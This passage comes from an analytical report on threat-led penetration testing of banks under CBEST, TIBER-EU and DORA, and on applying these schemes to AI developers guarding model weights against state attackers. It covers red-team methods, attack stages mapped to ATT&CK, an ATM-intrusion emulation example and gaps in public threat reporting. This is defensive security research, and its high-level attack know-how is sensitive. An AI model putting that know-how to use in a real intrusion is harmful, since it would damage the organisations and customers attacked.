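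The Bank also wants the intelligence to give the red team evidence to design and justify its plan. Red teams need that evidence because they are asking for permission to attack live systems. If Aldmoor's control team objects that nobody would enter the bank through a supplier, the red team can point to the cases in the provider's report. The evidence is also useful after the test, when Aldmoor has to decide whether to pay for repairs. An executive might dismiss a successful attack as a clever trick by the testers, but that is harder to do if analysts have recorded real attackers using the same method.

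Separation also helps with accountability, because the formal handover under CBEST passes responsibility from the provider to the red team. If the test turns out to have been unrealistic, the regulator can see whether the profile was wrong or the red team departed from it. Aldmoor could not easily trace the error if the same people had revised the profile while attacking.

The ECB also gives safety as a reason for hiring outside specialists, since inexperienced people could damage live systems. But neither safety nor the need for an unbiased view explains why the analysts and the testers should be different people, because a single outside team could be skilled, independent of the bank and able to produce evidence. The ECB's rule against undue influence is aimed at such a team, but the ECB doesn't say what it fears the testers would do.

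### The reasons they leave unstated

The main worry is probably that testers will favour the attacks they already know. A red team builds up tools and habits over many tests, and a scenario that uses them is cheaper to run. Suppose Aldmoor's testers are very good at deceptive emails and have never attacked a bank through its software suppliers. If they also wrote the profile of APTxx, they might conclude that the group prefers email. They could do this honestly, because most state groups have used several ways in and an analyst must decide which to emphasise. The ECB asks intelligence providers to show how they counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes. Separating the teams adds some protection, because the analysts have no attack tools of their own whose use they need to justify.

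Testers may also want a particular result. A red team that breaks into everything looks skilled, while one that hopes for more work may prefer a satisfied client. If the red team controlled the intelligence, it could make breaking in easier by assuming that the attacker already had a password it was unlikely to have, or please the client by choosing an attacker weak enough for the bank to stop. The Bank of England asks suppliers to report firms that distort a test, and requires firms to report suppliers that do so to CREST, which investigates.

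Hiring separate companies for threat intelligence and red teaming protects against a distorted test better than using two teams from one company. The second company reads the plan and the results, and could lose its own accreditation if it kept quiet about a problem. Analysts and testers who share an employer also share its interest in winning the next contract, even if neither group reports to the other. The EU rules allow a single company despite this weakness because the arrangement is simpler. It is hard to say how much the weakness matters in practice, because these arguments rest on incentives, and neither the ECB nor the European Commission cites a test that a combined team distorted.

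Incentives may also explain why the EU lets a firm supply its own red team but never its own intelligence. The European Commission gives no reason for the difference, but biased testing may be easier to detect than biased intelligence. The firm can check whether the testers copied the customer records, and the testers report their progress every week. But if Aldmoor's own analysts wrote that APTxx had no interest in payments, the red team would not attack the payment hub, so the test would not show that the analysts were wrong.

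### What separation costs

Because the analysts and testers are separate, the analysts have to pass on what they know through a report, and some of it gets lost. An analyst who has followed APTxx for years may know that the group usually waits several weeks before using a stolen password. In the report, the analyst may describe the group only as "patient". A tester who reads that might wait three days, and the defenders would then face a faster and more conspicuous attacker than the real one.

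Analysts may also write scenarios that a red team can't run. They might have good evidence that a state group tampers with network equipment before it reaches the customer, but a red team could hardly do the same without the manufacturer's consent. A tester would have spotted the problem before anyone wrote the scenario.

Separating the two also costs more. Aldmoor has to find, check and contract two suppliers, or one supplier with two teams, and pay them to read and discuss each other's work. It also has to trust more people to keep the test secret. The ECB notes that the security industry is small enough that a supplier's employees may know the bank's defenders, and recommends that the supplier use a code name for the bank even while preparing its quotation.

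Another difficulty is the shortage of qualified companies. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which drafted the regulation, received 111 responses to their consultation on it between December 2023 and March 2024. Respondents were very concerned about the requirements for threat intelligence providers and testers, and most considered them too strict given how few providers and testers were available. They objected to the requirements as a whole, so their responses are evidence of a small market but not of opposition to separation itself.

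### How the schemes reduce the cost

The schemes deal with the lost information and impractical scenarios by making the two groups work together. The Bank of England says the greatest efficiency gains come from early reviews of the draft intelligence and from the handover. The red team comments on the drafts to make sure it can carry out the scenarios. The two groups then work out the attack path and agree on the technical steps, so the red team can ask what "patient" means. In EU tests, the European Commission expects the testers to comment on the draft report, and the provider to explain the finished one to them in detail before the attack. The testers must also consult the provider about their plan.

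The provider keeps working during the attack. Under CBEST, it regularly reviews the Targeting Report with the red team, and they discuss any change to the scenarios with the control team and, if necessary, the regulator. If Aldmoor's testers use the stolen password too soon, the analyst can tell them. In an EU test, the provider supplies more intelligence when the control team asks for it. It also has a say in when the attack phase ends, along with the control team, the testers and the test manager, so someone who knows how long the real attacker would persist can object if the testers want to stop early.

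This cooperation gives the testers a way to influence the intelligence, which separation was supposed to prevent. The ECB asks them to review and comment on the provider's work but forbids undue influence, and it doesn't say when a comment becomes undue. Its definition of a conflict of interest suggests asking whose interest the comment serves. For example, a tester who says that the bank cannot legally allow an attack on a supplier's factory is helping to make the scenario workable. Asking for the attack to begin with an email because the team has a set of emails ready would serve the team instead.

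The two comments may sound alike in a meeting, since the second tester will probably also talk about feasibility. But that tester has to make the argument to the analysts, who can reject it, and in an EU test the test manager also hears it when the parties discuss the scenarios. In a combined team, the tester's preference could shape the profile before anyone outside the team had read it. Keeping the teams separate while they cooperate closely therefore still has some value, if the analysts are confident enough to disagree. Inexperienced analysts might well defer to the testers because they cannot check their technical objections.

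### Applying the rules to an AI developer

An AI developer that adopted one of these schemes voluntarily could decide how strictly to follow the rules, but the argument for an outside view is as strong as it is for a bank. The developer's security staff have already decided how someone might try to steal the model weights, and an outsider is more likely to think of a way they have ignored. The outsider also has to understand the target. The ECB wants at least one of the provider's staff to have an intermediate understanding of a bank's business and systems. At an AI developer, that would mean knowing where the weights are stored, which machines load them and which employees can read them. The provider would also need analysts who know how the most capable states operate, and the ECB suggests hiring people with a background in government intelligence. Few providers are likely to have staff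 with both kinds of knowledge.

The rules on independence would shrink this small market further. The company that knows most about state intrusions at an AI developer may be the one that monitors its network, and the rules would bar it from writing the scenarios. A developer that changed providers for each test could soon run out of them. The ECB also says a provider should not use what it learns in one test for other clients, so a provider could not openly build expertise by testing one AI developer after another.

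If the developer had to relax something, it could start with the rotation of providers, which is only a recommendation. It could also hire one company with two separate teams, as the EU allows. The ban on conflicts of interest is more important, since a company that defends the developer has a reason to avoid scenarios that would embarrass it.

Separation has an extra benefit when the attacker is a top-tier state actor whose methods are mostly unknown. The provider has to write down what it knows before the attack, so a reader can see which methods come from evidence about that state and which are borrowed, if the provider labels them honestly. A combined team could leave the profile vague, use its favourite methods and afterwards describe the result as an imitation of the state. The ECB says testers should aspire to run tests in which they can "mimic a nation state actor", but if the profile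 contains little evidence about that actor, they will have to rely on their own methods even when a separate provider wrote it.

Some of the missing knowledge may be secret. The EU rules have no general requirement for security clearance, but the authority can block a contract if the supplier does not meet the requirements of national security law. If an AI developer hired analysts with clearance and testers without it, the analysts might be allowed to describe an attack at the handover but not the evidence for it. The testers could then follow the scenario but not justify it, and the developer would have to trust the analysts' judgment that it was realistic.

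Clearing everybody would solve this but could exclude many testers and most of the developer's staff, particularly foreign citizens. A compromise would be to clear only the red team's leader and one member of the control team. They could examine the evidence for the others, although the developer would then depend on the judgement of two people.

An AI developer also has a better reason than most banks to use its own staff as the red team. The testers will look for a way to copy the model's weights, and an outside company that found one would know how to steal the developer's most valuable asset. The European Commission lists outside access to sensitive information among the risks that the control team must assess. The developer could reduce that risk by using an internal red team under the EU's conditions, but the threat intelligence provider would then be the only outsider involved, and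 bringing that work in-house too would be unwise. The ECB also allows the red team to consult a technical specialist who is not on the team and needs only a background check. An outside red team could therefore get help from one of the developer's engineers, though one more person would then know about the test.

The developer might also want its own models to do some of the red team's work, such as writing malware or planning the next step. The EU rules offer little help here because they are written for people, with requirements for CVs, years of experience and 12 months' employment. If the provider used the same model to rank attackers and draft scenarios, the analysts and the testers could be formally separate but still share the model's blind spots. Both would tend towards well-documented attacks, since these are most likely to appear in the model's training data. The developer could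 ask the provider to use a different model or none, and to state in its report which parts a model had drafted. The developer would also have to hide the red team's use of the model from its own security staff, who may monitor employees' use and could discover the test that way.

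## What completed tests and emulation exercises show

Red teams have carried out threat-led tests on banks for more than a decade, which should have produced plenty of evidence about how good the scenarios were, but little of it is public. Test reports explain how to break into a bank, so firms and regulators keep them confidential, and the authorities publish only summaries. The summaries mostly cover banks' weaknesses but contain some evidence about the scenarios.

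### What the authorities publish

The longest series of reports comes from Britain. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021), a letter to senior managers, summarised more than 400 findings from tests on 20 firms. The Bank's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023) covered 14 firms and more than 350 findings, but the Bank kept the detailed appendix private. The *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), released that December, was the first report that the regulators published in full, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA, BoE and PRA publish annual CBEST thematic report* (2023). Neither it nor the Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) gives the number of tests. The Bank's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests and 469 "successful tactics".

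That is about 36 successes per test, but the figure is hard to interpret. The Bank does not define a successful tactic or say how many attempts failed, which simulated attacker was behind each success, or how often the red team needed a leg-up. Without the number of failures, nobody can tell whether the scenarios were demanding. The rise from 400 to 469 is not a trend, because the earlier letters counted findings, which are weaknesses in the firm, rather than successful tactics.

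Some of the secrecy is deliberate. Hielkema and Kleijmeer (2019), in *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing*, describe the early Dutch tests, which their employer, the Dutch central bank, organised. Banks shared their lessons in person, not in writing, at small, strictly confidential meetings. The central bank also kept its supervisors out of the tests. Each institution gave the supervisor a summary of the results and allowed access to the details only at its own premises. Some people had worried that banks would avoid daring tests if they expected punishment for bad results. Confidentiality may therefore have made the scenarios more ambitious, but it also prevents outsiders from judging them.

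### Which attackers the red teams played

In 2023, 2024 and 2025, British red teams mainly simulated state actors, organised criminals and malicious insiders. *TIBER-DE* (Sinn, 2022), a presentation about tests overseen by Germany's central bank, lists the same attackers and gives three to five scenarios per test. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Open invitation to virtual TIBER-DK provider event* mentions organised crime groups and state-sponsored actors. Simulating a state is therefore routine, but none of the three central banks names the states or says how many scenarios each kind of attacker had. Readers can't tell whether a "highly capable" state actor was a particular intelligence service or a generic attacker with borrowed methods.

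The attackers' motives are a little more informative. In 2024 and 2025, the red teams most often played attackers who wanted to disrupt a service or make money. An AI developer would worry more about a thief who secretly copies its model weights. The 2023 report lists information theft among the motives, and the Bank of England found that scenarios targeted confidentiality, integrity and availability about equally often. But criminals also steal data, usually to extort money, so a scenario about confidentiality may not resemble espionage.

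The most frequent scenarios in 2025 involved compromised suppliers, deceived employees and malicious insiders. The Bank requires providers to consider insiders and suppliers in every test, which would make such scenarios common whatever real attackers were doing. How often a scenario is tested is therefore poor evidence of how often the attack occurs. Similarly, Sinn's slides list states among the attackers that red teams often simulate, but name ransomware groups, organised criminals and insiders as the greatest threat. The two lists may differ because authorities want scenarios to be severe as well as plausible.

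The Bank of England also reported that some scenarios combined several attackers "to improve realism", for example by having criminals blackmail an employee or a state group break in through a supplier. These combinations let the red team try unexpected routes through people and systems the bank trusts. But adding a condition to a scenario never makes it more probable. A provider could defend the combination only by showing that attackers had used it before.

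### Which methods worked

In 2025, the Bank for the first time mapped the methods that red teams commonly used to MITRE ATT&CK:

| Stage of the attack | Common method |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Collect employees' names, roles and email addresses from public sources |
| Initial access | Send tailored deceptive emails or enter through a compromised supplier |
| Persistence | Make a trusted program load malicious code, so that access survives a restart or a new password |
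| Privilege escalation | Steal network-wide credentials, or impersonate a privileged user without knowing the password |
| Credential access | Find passwords on shared drives and in configuration files, or try reused ones |
| Defence evasion | Encrypt or disguise malicious files and processes |
| Lateral movement | Use ordinary remote access tools with valid passwords |

Elsewhere in the report, the Bank of England says highly capable attackers use zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no patch yet), custom malware and AI-driven automation. Its summary of what the red teams did does not include zero-days or AI, although the Bank says the summary is not exhaustive.

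According to Sinn, German red teams used a wider range of methods, including zero-days and flaws that researchers had just presented at the Black Hat security conference. They also planted unauthorised devices and made deceptive phone calls to get past two-factor authentication. But in several tests they got in by trying the passwords "Corona21" and "Sommer21" on many accounts. Employees sometimes noticed an intruder in the building but let the person go.

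A red team imitating a state attacker may still fit that attacker's profile when it guesses a password, because states use simple methods too. In a commentary in the 2025 report, the NCSC, Britain's national cyber security authority, cites Volt Typhoon, a group that American authorities attribute to the Chinese state. It says the group relied on valid accounts to stay inside networks and used tools it found there. Several methods in the table would suit the group well.

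If a weak password gets the red team into the network, it has no reason to use the patience or rare skills that set the state apart in the profile, and the three kinds of attacker begin to look alike. The same weaknesses also recur. In Rowe's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, the consultant Carl Hunt said many of the problems in the 2025 report had lasted for years, including poor control of user accounts and networks without internal barriers. He also called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments".

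Scenarios seem to differ in difficulty. The Bank reported in 2023 that securely configured systems had disrupted the simpler attack routes of lower-skilled simulated attackers, and that firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. It did not explain how testers imitated different levels of skill. An AI developer that had already fixed its basic weaknesses would need that information, because its red team would have to rely on the harder parts of the attacker profile.

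### How a scenario changes during the test

Threat intelligence providers have little time to research each scenario. Sinn estimated the outside firms' work at 25 person-days for threat intelligence, 100 for the attack, and 20 for the closing phase and overheads. If a test has three to five scenarios, the provider has five to eight person-days for each, in which it must research both the bank and the attackers. A provider with years of files on a state group could write a good profile in a week, but one without them could do little more than summarise published reports.

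The scenario then changes during the attack. Marko Buuri of the Bank of Finland told students in *DORA and TLPT testing* (2026) that red teams commonly start with access the bank has given them, because breaking in is noisy and might expose the test. They may need several leg-ups after that, and they may find a better opportunity than the one in the plan. If the defenders catch them and learn of the test, both sides can switch to "purple teaming", in which the testers often continue with their planned actions while the defenders note what they detect.

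All of this helps the bank learn, but it weakens the test as evidence about the attacker. In Aldmoor's scenario 6, APTxx logs in through a supplier, installs a backdoor and steals the records of exiled opponents. If the control team provides the supplier's password and the red team then finds a copy of the records in an unprotected folder, the red team has reached the flag without the backdoor and used almost nothing from the profile, but the summary could still read "state actor obtained customer records".

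Buuri's list of common red team blunders includes underestimating the defences of financial firms and relying too confidently on basic off-the-shelf tools with little tailoring, which risks detection. Catching such a tool shows that a bank can detect that tool, but a top-tier state actor would probably have tested its own tools against the bank's security products beforehand. Buuri also warns testers against treating the project as a test of their own skills and delaying a leg-up for too long, since that leaves less time for the later stages, where a bank might learn more.

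The results also depend on who carries out the attack. Like the ECB, the Bank of England now strongly encourages firms to change providers between tests, and it says regulators will ask firms for their reasons if they do not. A new provider brings different methods, so some of what looks like the attacker's behaviour must come from the provider. Hielkema and Kleijmeer say that testers may favour the attacks they know, and give this as the reason the Dutch scheme separated intelligence from testing.

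The Dutch pilot tests in 2017 led the central bank to organise the general study of threats to the financial sector centrally, instead of having each bank's provider do its own. This cut costs and made the way testers portrayed attackers more consistent. Consistency lets authorities compare tests with one another, but if the shared study is wrong about a state, every test that uses it will repeat the mistake.

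Scenario X also came out of the Dutch programme. Hielkema and Kleijmeer write that the red team would develop it during the attack phase, using what it had learned about the bank. Such a scenario can reveal a lot about the bank's exposure to new techniques, but it is weaker evidence about any attacker, because the red team starts from the weaknesses it has found and then considers who might exploit them.

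### What it takes to copy a named group

Some exercises try to reproduce one group's known behaviour, an approach called adversary emulation. According to Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT*, red teams in Denmark mimic the real TTPs of active groups. Buuri's lecture uses two 2025 reports by the security company Group-IB to show how a tester might build such an exercise from public sources. The example is UNC2891, a group that attacked cash machines.

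The group had broken into at least two Indonesian banks. In at least one case, it got in through a device that someone had attached to the cash machine network. Buuri arranges the attack in three parts:

- **In.** Someone connects a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, with a mobile modem behind a cash machine. The group sets up a lasting foothold on a mail server with internet access.
- **Through.** The group moves towards the servers that run the cash machines. It installs a backdoor and a rootkit (software that conceals an intruder), and uses a Linux feature to hide its programs from the list of running processes.
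- **Out.** The group makes fraudulent cash withdrawals.

Buuri notes that the bank detected and countered the attack before the group reached its "assumed" goal, so the last step didn't happen. The investigators had good reason for the assumption, since the group had tried to install software that would have forged approvals for withdrawals. But a red team that completed the scenario would be relying on an inference for the step in which the bank loses money.

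The path also leaves out how the group chose its victims, who planted the device and how long the group waited between steps, so a red team would have to invent all three. These gaps hardly matter for a bank worried about cash machines, because its defenders need to recognise the hidden device and the forged approvals. They would matter more in a scenario about a state that recruits insiders and waits for months, because its choice of people and its timing might decide whether anyone noticed.

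MITRE, the American non-profit organisation behind ATT&CK, publishes emulation plans that serve a similar purpose for named groups, including the Russian state group APT29. Each plan turns public reports into repeatable steps, so different testers can run the same attack against different defences and compare how well those defences work. But the plans can include only behaviour that someone detected and published, so they share any gaps in the original reports. The US cyber agency CISA publishes accounts of some of its red team assessments, which describe how the testers got in and what the defenders missed. Like the CBEST reports, these accounts are mainly evidence about defenders.

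### The scores for threat intelligence

The only published scores for threat intelligence in CBEST come from an assessment of the firm's own intelligence staff after the attack, and do not measure the scenarios. In the related STAR-FS scheme's version of this assessment, the provider sets the firm a target of between 2 and 5 out of 5, according to the Bank of England's *STAR-FS Threat Intelligence Maturity Assessment Guide*.

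In 2023 and 2024, firms scored lowest on planning their intelligence work and on carrying it out. In 2025, they rated carrying it out as their strongest area, and scores in every area beat their targets. The improvement may not be real, because each cycle covers different firms and the targets depend on the provider's judgement. The scores have some bearing on scenarios because a firm with weak intelligence staff will struggle to question the profile it receives. Firms may well have been weak in several of the years when these tests took place.

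### Whether the real attacker would have done the same

Authorities sometimes call a completed scenario realistic. DNB, the Dutch central bank, offers firms in voluntary tests an extra crisis exercise based on a scenario that has "proved to be realistic" during the attack phase. A red team can prove that an attack is feasible at a particular firm, but not that the attacker in the profile would choose it. Proof of feasibility is still valuable for a crisis exercise, because executives can't dismiss the scenario as far-fetched. The Bundesbank's *TIBER-DE* also uses "successful" in a narrow sense, to mean that the participants performed the test correctly.

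An inaccurate profile matters more when the red team fails than when it succeeds. If a red team playing a top-tier state actor copies an AI developer's model weights, the developer has found a route that it must close, even if the real state would have used a different one. If the red team fails, the developer learns only that this team could not succeed with these methods in the time it had. To conclude that the state would have failed too, the developer would need to know that the profile was accurate and that the testers came close to the state's skill. Neither is likely at OC5, so a red team's failure is weak evidence that the developer is safe from such an attacker.

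If the red team needed a leg-up, the developer would also have to judge whether the state could have gained the same access without help. For an OC5 operation, it would be rash to assume the state could not.

One way to check a profile would be to compare the scenario with a later attack by the same group. The CBEST reports from 2023 to 2025 make no such comparison, and neither do Sinn, Buuri, or Hielkema and Kleijmeer. If APTxx broke into Aldmoor two years after the test, investigators could compare its route, tools and pace with the scenario. But Aldmoor would have repaired the weaknesses the red team used, so a different route would not prove that the profile had been wrong. APTxx might also have changed its methods, and the bank might never discover the attack.

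Regulators could avoid some of these problems by comparing many scenarios with many incidents, since they see both the intelligence reports and firms' reports of real incidents. They could record which ATT&CK techniques each profile predicted, and check later how often the named groups used them against any firm in the sector. This would work best for criminals, who attack often, and would not work for an intelligence service whose operations nobody detects, because there would be no incidents to compare.

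In its commentary in the 2025 report, the NCSC makes a rough version of this comparison. The red teams had exploited help desks that did little to check callers' identities, and the NCSC notes that the criminal group Scattered Spider has persuaded help desk staff to reset passwords. It also recommends internal network barriers, which many tested firms lacked, as a defence against Volt Typhoon. The tests and the real attacks therefore share some methods, but the match is loose, since many attackers use these methods and the Bank doesn't say whether any provider had profiled either group. Investigators have also caught both groups and described them in public, which makes them the easiest kind of attacker for a test to imitate accurately.

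## What public reporting reveals and misses about elite state operators

A profile based on open sources can include only what somebody has detected, analyzed and published. The most careful state operations can go undetected, unexplained or unpublished.

### How an intrusion becomes a public report

Public reporting starts when somebody notices the intruder. Security companies detect many intruders through software on their customers' computers, which sends suspicious files and behaviour to the companies' analysts. Once analysts recognise a tool on one machine, they can look for it on all the others. They have 200 chances to find malware that a group uses against 200 organisations, but almost nothing to search for when an operation builds a tool for one victim and logs in with real passwords wherever it can. Phones and network routers usually don't run this kind of security software.

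Victims often fail to notice an intrusion themselves. Google's incident response company, Mandiant, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that 57% of the organisations in its 2024 investigations first heard about the intrusion from someone else, sometimes through the attacker's ransom note. Victims of espionage don't receive ransom notes, so they have one fewer way of finding out.

Investigators then reconstruct the attack from logs, disks and any malware they can recover. A careful intruder deletes its tools, keeps malware in memory where a restart will erase it, and may stay longer than the victim keeps its logs. If a company stores logs for six months and discovers a two-year-old intrusion, investigators can see what the intruder did recently but probably not how it got in. The published report then lacks the initial break-in, and a red team has to invent that part of its scenario.

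The next step is attribution. Under its threat intelligence framework, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, uses technical evidence such as methods, infrastructure and malware to link an intrusion to a known attacker, but leaves it to political authorities to say which state was responsible. If it can't make the link, it tracks the unknown attacker under a numbered label, such as UTA-53, and may later merge it with a known group.

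This kind of matching works only if attackers repeat themselves. A service that uses new tools and servers for every operation may appear in the record under several unrelated numbers, each with a single incident. CERT-EU uses information in its reports only if the source has a good track record and the claim is at least probably true. This rule is sensible, but it excludes an accurate first report from an unknown researcher, which may be the only account of a rare operation.

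Finally, someone has to decide to publish the findings. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) describe security companies' public reports as mainly advertising for the companies' paid reports and protection services. They identify an unusual method, a high-profile victim and a high-profile attacker as what makes an operation worth writing up. Their evidence for these criteria is modest, consisting of public statements, earlier research and one formal interview with a researcher at a large vendor.

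A top-tier state operation could easily meet all three criteria. Such operations are hard to detect, but a company that catches one has good reason to announce it, which partly makes up for that difficulty. The public record therefore contains a few very detailed accounts of exceptional operations, but only of those that somebody caught.

Companies and governments also have reasons to keep quiet. The victim may have insisted on confidentiality, an investigation may still be under way, or publication may prompt the attackers to change their tools. Governments want to protect the sources that told them about the attack. Naming a state can bring retaliation, which helps explain why companies attributed operations to a particular state with reasonable confidence in only about half of the reports that Maschmeyer and his co-authors studied.

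### Whose attacks get written up

Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay analysed 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the companies' reports (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, such as activists and journalists, and 22 made those attacks their main subject.

The neglect affects profiles of even the best-known groups. The companies published 57 reports on APT28, a group that American prosecutors have identified with Russian military intelligence, and only 15 mentioned civil society. But when Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined one of APT28's email campaigns, it found that civil society made up 21% of the targets, just behind governments at 24%. A provider who relied on the companies' reports would have a poor account of the group's targets, though a good one of its methods.

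Paid reports may be less skewed. Bouwman and colleagues studied two paid vendors and found that civil society was the third most common subject of their reports, after government and finance. The two studies sorted reports differently, so they are hard to compare. Either way, an AI developer is a rich and prominent target, so security companies have a strong incentive to write about attacks on organisations like it.

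Which attackers get reported matters more for an AI developer. *A Decade-long Landscape of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Yuldoshkhujaev, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,509 public technical reports from 2014 to 2023. It counted 62 Chinese campaigns against the United States and reported a ratio of 31 to 1 between the two countries, which implies only two American campaigns against China. It also counted 232 cases from China, 229 from Russia and 125 from Iran.

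The counts probably understate American spying on China. Maschmeyer and his co-authors note that most threat intelligence companies are based in North America and expect them to concentrate on their customers' adversaries. American operations may also be harder to detect, and the counts can't distinguish between the two explanations. The longest campaign in the collection, Project Sauron, lasted from June 2011 to April 2016, and the researchers describe the attacker as suspected to be based in the United States. Kaspersky, a Russian company, was one of the two firms that exposed it.

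### How little two paid vendors overlap

A provider can also buy intelligence. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two of the market leaders. The researchers had access because one of them worked as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both, but they could not name the vendors or the organisation. They collected 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. Indicators are technical traces of an attack, such as the address of a server the attackers used, a web domain or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

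Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those attackers appeared in both collections. The highest overlap for any attacker was 21%, for server addresses. When an indicator appeared in both, the later vendor listed it more than a month after the other on average, though this estimate is based on only 16 cases where one vendor was first and 28 where the other was.

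Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals live in an area, and their method gives an idea of how many indicators both vendors may have missed. Suppose each vendor lists 1,000 indicators for an attacker and 77 appear on both lists, which is 4% of the 1,923 different indicators. The second vendor has found 7.7% of the first vendor's indicators. If it has also found 7.7% of all the indicators that exist, the total is about 13,000 (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 77), and the two vendors together have found about 15% of them.

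The method assumes that the vendors search independently and that every indicator is equally easy to find, neither of which is true. The vendors have different customers, so they see different victims, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimated total too high. Some indicators are easy for everyone to find, which has the opposite effect. The true share could be well above or below 15%, but either vendor is unlikely to have seen most of what these attackers did.

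The result is less worrying for a red team than for a company that uses indicators to block attacks. Attackers change servers quickly, so two vendors could record different addresses and still describe the same methods. Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators but not the TTPs in the reports, and their data are from 2018 or earlier.

Subscribers pay partly for access to the vendor's analysts. The researchers found that leading vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and the customers they interviewed could typically submit about ten questions a year to the analysts. One customer had a vendor analyst working half-time on its needs. A provider profiling a state group could ask what the vendor had left out of its reports, but the vendor couldn't describe an operation it had never seen.

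The Bank of England's 2016 CBEST guide to buying threat intelligence is of limited help here because it covers only criminally motivated attacks from outside the firm. It excludes insiders and physical threats, which a top-tier state may use.

### How much of a profile the reports can fill

Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues looked for ten kinds of information in each of 1,509 reports, using a language model for most of them and a pattern-matching tool for the technical identifiers. Only one report contained all ten.

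| Information | Share of reports that included it |
|---|---|
| Malware | 85.3% |
| Target sector | 81.4% |
| How the attackers first got in | 78.6% |
| Name of the attacker | 72.2% |
| Victim's country | 58.7% |
| Whether the attackers used a zero-day | 55.6% |
| Catalogue numbers of the flaws they exploited | 27.6% |
| Duration of the attack | 15.6% |
| MITRE ATT&CK technique numbers | 11.6% |
| Rules for detecting the malware | 8.7% |

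The low figure for ATT&CK exaggerates the problem, because a report can describe a technique without giving its number, and MITRE only released the catalogue in 2015. The figure for duration is more worrying, because a red team that wants to imitate a patient state attacker needs to know how long the attackers waited between steps. About five in six reports did not give even the total length of the attack.

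A provider can fill some gaps by combining reports. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) tested automated tools that extract ATT&CK techniques from text and found that using several reports on a campaign improved coverage by about 26% over using one. Most tools stopped improving after 10 to 15 reports. Combining reports therefore helps in profiling a widely reported group like APT28, but an operation that only one company has investigated won't have ten independent accounts to combine.

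*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) examined the public catalogues. ATT&CK listed 152 groups, and Malpedia, a larger public collection of malware and attackers, listed 800. Half of the ATT&CK groups had 14 or fewer techniques linked to them, while Lazarus, a North Korean group, had 92. Of the 839 techniques in ATT&CK, 388 (46.3%) were not linked to any group, although MITRE presumably included them because somebody had seen an attacker use them.

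The researchers also found that ATT&CK omitted techniques mentioned in its own sources. They searched the reports that ATT&CK cites for explicit technique numbers and found them in only 122 of the 920 they could download. Those 122 reports covered 63 groups and mentioned 470 different techniques, more than the 451 that ATT&CK lists for all 152 groups. So a provider should read the original reports as well as the catalogue. Some techniques will still be missing because, as *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) notes in its own analysis of ATT&CK data, the catalogue covers only techniques that experts identified and reported after attacks.

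Even a complete entry may not distinguish one attacker from others. Saha and colleagues found that only 52 of the 152 ATT&CK groups (34%) had a technique that no other group used. Software was more distinctive, since 73% of the groups had a program of their own. But when the researchers combined the two catalogues and added every exploited flaw and technique number they could find, 64% of the groups still had nothing unique to them. Seventy-nine groups used the most common technique, persuading a user to open a malicious file. A red team that follows a profile with nothing unique in it could therefore imitate dozens of groups at once.

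Some techniques that appear unique to one group aren't. APT28 was the only group in the catalogue linked to flooding a network with traffic, one of the most common attacks on the internet. The researchers put this down to incomplete records.

If providers use a language model to fill gaps in public reporting, a group's profile may include plausible guesses about attackers in general, with nothing to distinguish them from evidence about that group. Saha and colleagues gave GPT-4 a report on a group called Lyceum, after removing a table that listed eight techniques. The model returned eleven techniques, of which two were in the table, two more were correct, and seven were wrong. One of the wrong answers was that the group searched the victim's network for other machines. When asked for a justification, the model answered that the report didn't mention this but that many backdoors do it.

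### How long intruders stay and which flaws they use

Mandiant's annual figures are the usual source for how long intruders go undetected. The median was 11 days in the intrusions it investigated in 2024, compared with 416 days in 2011. The drop is due partly to better detection and partly to the growth of ransomware, whose operators announce themselves within days. The median was 26 days when victims learned of the intrusion from an outsider other than the attacker.

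Reported durations are much longer for state campaigns. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues could date 235 campaigns, with a median duration of 137 days. They counted from the earliest known activity to the latest, so a campaign that started before anyone was looking appears shorter than it was. Even so, 137 days is almost 20 weeks, compared with TIBER-EU's minimum of 12 weeks for the attack phase. Neither set of figures includes undiscovered operations, which may last the longest.

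Zero-day counts are also incomplete, because they include only the zero-days whose use somebody has discovered. A state that uses one sparingly, against a few victims, may keep it out of the figures for years. Google's *Hello 0-Days, My Old Friend* (2025) reports 75 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2024, down from 98 in 2023. Google's analysts could link only 34 of the 75 to a particular kind of attacker, and they attributed more than half of those to state-backed groups and customers of commercial spyware companies.

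In the ten-year collection, 13.5% of the campaigns involved zero-days, and their use fell after 2016. Yuldoshkhujaev and colleagues suggest that attackers could often rely on flaws that victims had failed to patch, or that zero-days had become too expensive. Both are plausible, but states may also have become better at hiding them. Among the 128 flaws in reports that gave both catalogue numbers and dates, 52% counted as zero-days. That figure is probably too high because the researchers included any flaw whose public entry appeared during the campaign, even if the attackers only began using it afterwards.

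Some researchers explicitly allow for the attacks that public sources miss. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) measures how often public sources gave advance signs of an attack, and counts only attacks that left at least one such sign. In one version of the analysis, reports from leading security vendors covered 66.7% of these attacks on their own. If an equal number of attacks left no advance sign, the true coverage would be about 33%. The number of such attacks is unknown, so the true coverage can't be calculated.

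### Leaked tools and contractor files

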